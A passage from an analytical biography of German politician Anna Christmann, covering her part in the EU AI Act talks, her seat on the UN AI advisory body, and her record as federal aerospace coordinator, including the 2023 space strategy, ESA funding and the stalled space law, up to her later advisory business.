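The hardest question in the last weeks was how to regulate general-purpose models, then often called foundation models, which can be used to build many different products. The Parliament wanted binding duties for every developer of such models. Germany, France and Italy jointly proposed that developers follow codes of conduct, an approach the German AI Association (2023) summed up as "mandatory self-regulation". Supporters of the lighter approach feared that heavy duties would hold back young European developers. Their opponents replied that a company building a product on someone else's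 model cannot check that model properly, so the duties would fall on the wrong firm. Start-ups had an interest on both sides, since a few develop models and many more build on them.

On 8 November 2023 Christmann attended the Bundestag's digital committee for the BMWK as it discussed a motion by The Left for sustainable and socially just regulation of AI (Bundestag minutes, 2023). She returned a week later with Brönstrup, alongside representatives of the digital ministry (Bundestag minutes, 2023). Both sessions took place shortly before the three governments' joint position became public.

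She was therefore one of the people who answered to parliament for German policy at the decisive stage. This is not evidence that she personally favoured self-regulation, because commissioners present the ministry's line at committee meetings and the joint position was a compromise among three governments.

The negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, and the government reported on it to the committee on 13 December, according to the agenda in the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 54. Sitzung* (2023). The final law imposes binding duties on providers of general-purpose models, with stricter ones for the most powerful models, rather than relying on self-regulation alone.

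The government had more success in Brussels with sandboxes. The BMWK reported that Germany had brought extensive rules for AI sandboxes into the Act, giving start-ups preferential access and a right to advice and support. This was the part of the Act closest to Christmann's own field. At home, however, the government received its lowest score on sandboxes.

In the list of achievements she drew up a year later, she did not mention the Act at all.

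### The United Nations advisory body

From 2023 to 2024 Christmann sat on the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, which UN Secretary-General António Guterres set up in October 2023. Its 39 members came from governments, companies, universities and civil society and served in a personal capacity, so she did not represent the BMWK. She had already served on the study commission on artificial intelligence and spent two years in government.

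The body published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. Its members proposed an international scientific panel to assess AI's capabilities and risks, and a regular dialogue in which governments would compare their rules. They also proposed an exchange on technical standards, a network to train people in countries with little expertise, a global fund to give those countries access to computing power, and common principles for handling training data. A small AI office in the UN Secretariat would coordinate this work. The members did not call for an international agency with enforcement powers, although they thought one might become necessary later.

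All 39 members share responsibility for the report, and none of the recommendations can be traced to Christmann in particular. Two of the recommendations were carried out in August 2025, when the UN General Assembly established the scientific panel and the dialogue between governments.

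## Aerospace coordinator, and her work since leaving office

As aerospace coordinator, Christmann coordinated space policy across the ministries for economics, foreign affairs, defence, digital affairs and transport, the interior, and education and research. The economics ministry (BMWK) had the lead. She was also a contact for people outside government.

In one of her first meetings, she spoke online with six German astronauts who had flown 11 missions between them. *New aerospace coordinator of Germany e-meets with veteran German astronauts*, a report by the astronauts' association ASE, lists what they discussed: independent European access to space, longer operation of the International Space Station, the growing risk of collisions in orbit, and public support for human spaceflight. The government was about to renew its space strategy, and the astronauts wanted to give their views early.

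Two organisations turn German space policy into projects. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) does research and houses the German Space Agency, which manages much of the federal money for space. The European Space Agency (ESA), which had 22 member states in 2022, runs missions that are too large for one country. Under its "geographic return" principle, ESA gives each member's industry contracts roughly in proportion to what that member pays in, so a German pledge to ESA also brings orders to German companies.

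Christmann could not decide how much Germany spent on space, because each ministry paid for its part of space policy out of its own budget, which the Bundestag had to approve. She also could not write the planned space law, which was the job of a unit in the BMWK.

There is much less evidence of what she did for aviation, the other half of her title. A few months into the job, she told Jerzy (2022), in *Aerospace for climate protection*, that aerospace research was crucial for climate protection, mobility, digitalisation and security. This statement of her priorities does not show what she achieved for the aircraft industry.

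### The pledge to ESA in 2022

ESA's members set their contributions at ministerial conferences every few years. At the 2022 conference in Paris, Germany pledged €3.5 billion for programmes up to 2025, about 21 per cent of the members' €16.9 billion total. According to DLR, Habeck and Christmann led the German delegation. DLR's magazine remarked on how senior the delegation was.

The conference also extended European use of the ISS to at least 2030, as the astronauts had hoped. Christmann helped represent Germany in Paris, but a pledge of this size needed the minister's support and money from the federal budget, so it is impossible to tell how much of the amount was due to her.

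### The space strategy of 2023

The government's previous space strategy dated from 2010, and the coalition had promised a new one. By April 2023, some members of the Bundestag were losing patience, and they complained in a written question that the new strategy had not got beyond the announcement stage (Deutscher Bundestag, 2023).

The cabinet adopted the space strategy on 27 September 2023. Habeck wrote the foreword and signed the Bundesregierung's letter (2023) sending it to the Bundesrat. Christmann defended the strategy in a statement carried by SpaceWatch.Global (2023), arguing that people depend on space for their safety, for looking after the Earth and for everyday life, even if space seems remote.

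In the strategy itself, the Bundesregierung (2023) set goals up to 2030 in nine fields, from European cooperation to research and the recruitment of skilled staff. It justified the new strategy with figures on how much had changed since the last one:

| | 2010 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| States active in space | 50 | 100 |
| Rocket launches in the year | 70 | 179 (2022) |
| Satellites launched in the year | 124 | 2,500 (2022) |
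| Pieces of debris over 10 cm in orbit | 15,000 | 36,500 (2023) |
| Civil space budgets of all governments | $36.8 billion | $55.3 billion (2022) |

The far-right AfD later asked what was new compared with 2010. The BMWK named the promotion of private space companies, the fight against climate change and the responsible use of space. It also said that satellites were becoming part of the country's critical infrastructure. This fairly describes how the sector had changed but gives little detail about changes in policy.

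The strategy uses "NewSpace" for a way of doing business that involves commercial customers, private investors, fast innovation and more risk. Germany had 125 space start-ups in 2021, but the industry as a whole still depended mainly on public contracts and earned at most a quarter of its turnover on the private market.

The government's main answer was to act as an "anchor customer". The state promises to buy launches from a company instead of paying it to develop a rocket to official specifications, and the company can use that promise to raise private capital. Germany wanted ESA to do the same by holding a competition in which European rocket companies would bid for launches. The strategy also included a Space Innovation Hub, where young companies could meet civilian and military buyers.

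Some of this began before Christmann's term. The German Space Agency had started a €25 million competition for small rockets in May 2020, and the initiative for small satellites began in 2021. The hub and the European competition are better evidence of a new direction. Both were still part of German policy in November 2025, when the next government called the European competition essential to Europe's launch capacity.

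Satellites already supplied much of what scientists know about climate change. Germany's EnMAP satellite, launched in April 2022, records 224 spectral channels and can show forest damage and soil properties. The GRACE missions, which Germany runs with the United States, measure small changes in the Earth's gravity, from which researchers can work out how much groundwater a region has lost or how fast glaciers are melting.

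The government now also planned a satellite monitoring system that would locate individual sources of carbon dioxide and methane and estimate how much they emit. It wanted public authorities to use satellite data routinely, for example in farming, forestry and choosing sites for wind and solar power.

Early in her term, Christmann linked security to climate observation in *Green Space*, a 2022 interview in Raumfahrt Concret. She argued that Earth observation provides information about both the climate and the military situation, as the daily satellite pictures of the war in Ukraine showed. She thought Germany should examine its own capacities and build up such services permanently.

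In line with this, the strategy set out that Germany would expand its ability to track objects in orbit by 2030 and lead the work on a European catalogue of them. The government also repeated its commitment not to carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles, which produce clouds of debris. It left military questions to a separate space security strategy, which the next coalition also included in its plans in 2025, according to the law firm CMS's *Galaktische Ambitionen*.

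### The argument about money

The strategy came without new money. Every measure that cost anything depended on the funds available in the ministries' budgets.

Industry and the opposition received the government's space strategy coolly. Table.Media's *Raumfahrt* (2023) reported their warning that Germany was losing the race into space. Das Parlament noted that the CDU/CSU thought the strategy lacked a clear commitment to German astronauts. The Bundestag debated the strategy for 40 minutes on 11 October and then sent it to the economics committee, according to Deutscher Bundestag's *Debatte über Raumfahrtstrategie der Bundesregierung* (2023).

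In April 2023 the aerospace industry's association, BDLI, wanted the national programme, which pays for German projects outside ESA, to grow to about €750 million a year in the long run (BDLI 2023). It put the German contribution to ESA at €4 billion for the coming years, half a billion above DLR's figure for the Paris pledge. It also suggested using climate and European recovery funds for space, as it said France and Italy were doing. BDLI's members would have received much of this money, but the governing SPD made a similar request the same month. SPD-Fraktion's *Deutschlands Rolle im Weltraum* (2023) called for a national budget that would let Germany deal with its partners as an equal.

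The harshest criticism came from the AfD, which in April 2024 called the strategy a collection of declarations of intent and complained of budget cuts and missing targets. The Bundesregierung (2024) replied that the strategy was meant to set priorities, with long-term goals in each field and key projects to start first. It did not respond to the complaint about budget cuts. The reply came from the BMWK, so it does not show what Christmann herself thought of the budget.

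In its defence, the government could cite its own figures, which showed that Germany's civil space budget had grown by almost two thirds since 2010, while governments worldwide had increased theirs by about half. But most of Germany's increase came before Christmann took office.

The annual payments to ESA then fell. The Greens, by now in opposition, asked in 2025 why the budget for ESA had gone from €1.04 billion in 2024 to €939 million in 2025 and €982 million in the draft for 2026. The Bundesregierung (2025) simply referred them to the budget procedure. It gave these figures for all space spending in the 2026 draft, without the basic funding of DLR:

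| Ministry | Space budget, 2026 draft |
|---|---|
| Economics | €1,287 million |
| Transport | €345 million |
| Research, technology and space | €137 million |
| Total | €1,769 million |

The transport ministry's share included €123 million for weather satellites. The CDU/CSU had promised more before the election. In a January 2025 position paper, it called for clearly higher research funding and a return to the leading European position that it believed Germany had held under its own governments (CDU/CSU, 2025).

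### A space law that did not arrive

Under the United Nations' Outer Space Treaty, a state has to authorise and supervise what its private companies do in space, and it is liable to other states for the damage they cause. Germany had no general law for this. If a German company's satellite damaged a foreign one, the federal government might have to pay and could not recover the money from the company. The AfD pointed out that even Liechtenstein had a space law from the beginning of 2024.

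The BMWK resumed work on a law after the cabinet had adopted the strategy. The unit in charge had eight staff, all of whom had other duties too. On 4 September 2024 the cabinet agreed on the main points, which the Bundesregierung (2024) sent to the Bundestag:

- Companies would need a licence for space activities and for launch sites. They would have to show that they were reliable, had taken precautions against debris and had planned how to end the mission.
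- A group of satellites with a common function would count as one activity, so that a company would not need a separate licence for each satellite.
- The government could reclaim damages from the operator, up to 10 per cent of its average annual turnover and never more than €50 million. The limit would not apply to intent or gross negligence.
- The armed forces could demand priority access to private space services for defence, in return for payment.

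The limit on liability, above which the taxpayer would carry the risk, was the most important point for start-ups. A company with an average turnover of €5 million would have to insure itself for €500,000, and only companies with a turnover of €500 million or more would reach the maximum.

BDLI's *Eckpunkte Weltraumgesetz* (2024) welcomed the plan and asked the ministry to involve the industry early in the drafting. In November 2024, the month the coalition broke up, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) still expected a draft before the end of the year.

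A year later, the next government was only "examining" whether to resume the project. By October 2026 the research ministry had a draft that would give the armed forces far-reaching access to private space activities, according to the news report *Bundeswehr soll Vorrang bei privaten Weltraumaktivitäten erhalten* (2026). That idea was already in the 2024 paper. Christmann's government can therefore take some credit for the groundwork, but it took more than two and a half years to agree on the main points and left too little time for the law.

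### The 2025 election and the end of the post

Christmann wanted to stay in parliament. In her application to the Stuttgart Greens, *Mit Euch für Stuttgart*, she promised to work for investment in railways, schools, new technology, clean energy, digital administration and security. She described her work on start-ups and innovation, but did not mention space, aviation or the coordinator's post, although Baden-Württemberg has a large space industry.

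Christmann entered the Bundestag through the state list in 2017 and 2021, after losing the constituency both times. In February 2025 she won neither a constituency nor a list seat and left parliament after two terms. Her later speaker profiles give the year she left but no reason.

On 7 May 2025, the new government of CDU/CSU and SPD abolished the coordinator's post with immediate effect and transferred the work to the ministries' own units (Bundesregierung, 2025). It scrapped 25 posts for commissioners and coordinators in the same decision, so this was hardly a judgement on Christmann's performance. Her start-up post was not among them. Table.Media's *Beauftragte, Bevollmächtigte und Koordinatoren der Bundesregierung*, a comparison of the old and new appointments, shows that the maritime coordinator did get a successor.

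Space itself became more prominent when the research ministry, under Dorothee Bär of the CSU, took responsibility for it and added the word to its name. According to the Greens' question that prompted the Bundesregierung's *100-Tage-Bilanz von Bundesministerin Dorothee Bär* (2025), she told the Bundestag that she wanted all technology and innovation policy under single control. If one ministry does control space policy, there is less need for a coordinator between ministries.

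In November 2025, however, the ministry was still completing its new department for space and security, and the economics and transport ministries still held most of the money in the draft budget. The government had not yet decided whether to replace the 2023 strategy, but it cited the strategy's anchor-customer model as one of its own ways of attracting private capital.

### SAI Europe and her present positions

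After leaving office, Christmann founded SAI Europe, a limited company, and is its chief executive. Tech Show Frankfurt, a technology trade fair that lists her as a speaker, calls the company her "innovation agency" and says she advises technology start-ups and shapes the European innovation ecosystem. According to Berlin Science Week, she advises start-ups and other organisations on work that combines technology, policy and public funding.

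Speaker profiles usually rely on what the speaker supplies, and these two share several sentences almost word for word. The profiles are therefore good evidence of how Christmann presents her business, but not of its size or success. Neither names a client. The work is close to her old brief, and presumably a large part of what she can offer is her knowledge of how ministries award money.

Her description of her time in government has also changed a little. She left the EU AI Act out of the achievements she listed in 2024, but both profiles include it. She again words her role carefully, saying that she "participated" in European debates on regulation.

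Berlin Science Week also lists her as a member of the senates of the Max Planck Society and the Leibniz Association, two of Germany's large research organisations. These senates are supervisory bodies that include people from politics and business as well as science, so her seats give her a voice in research policy. She was also a moderator at Berlin Science Week in 2026.
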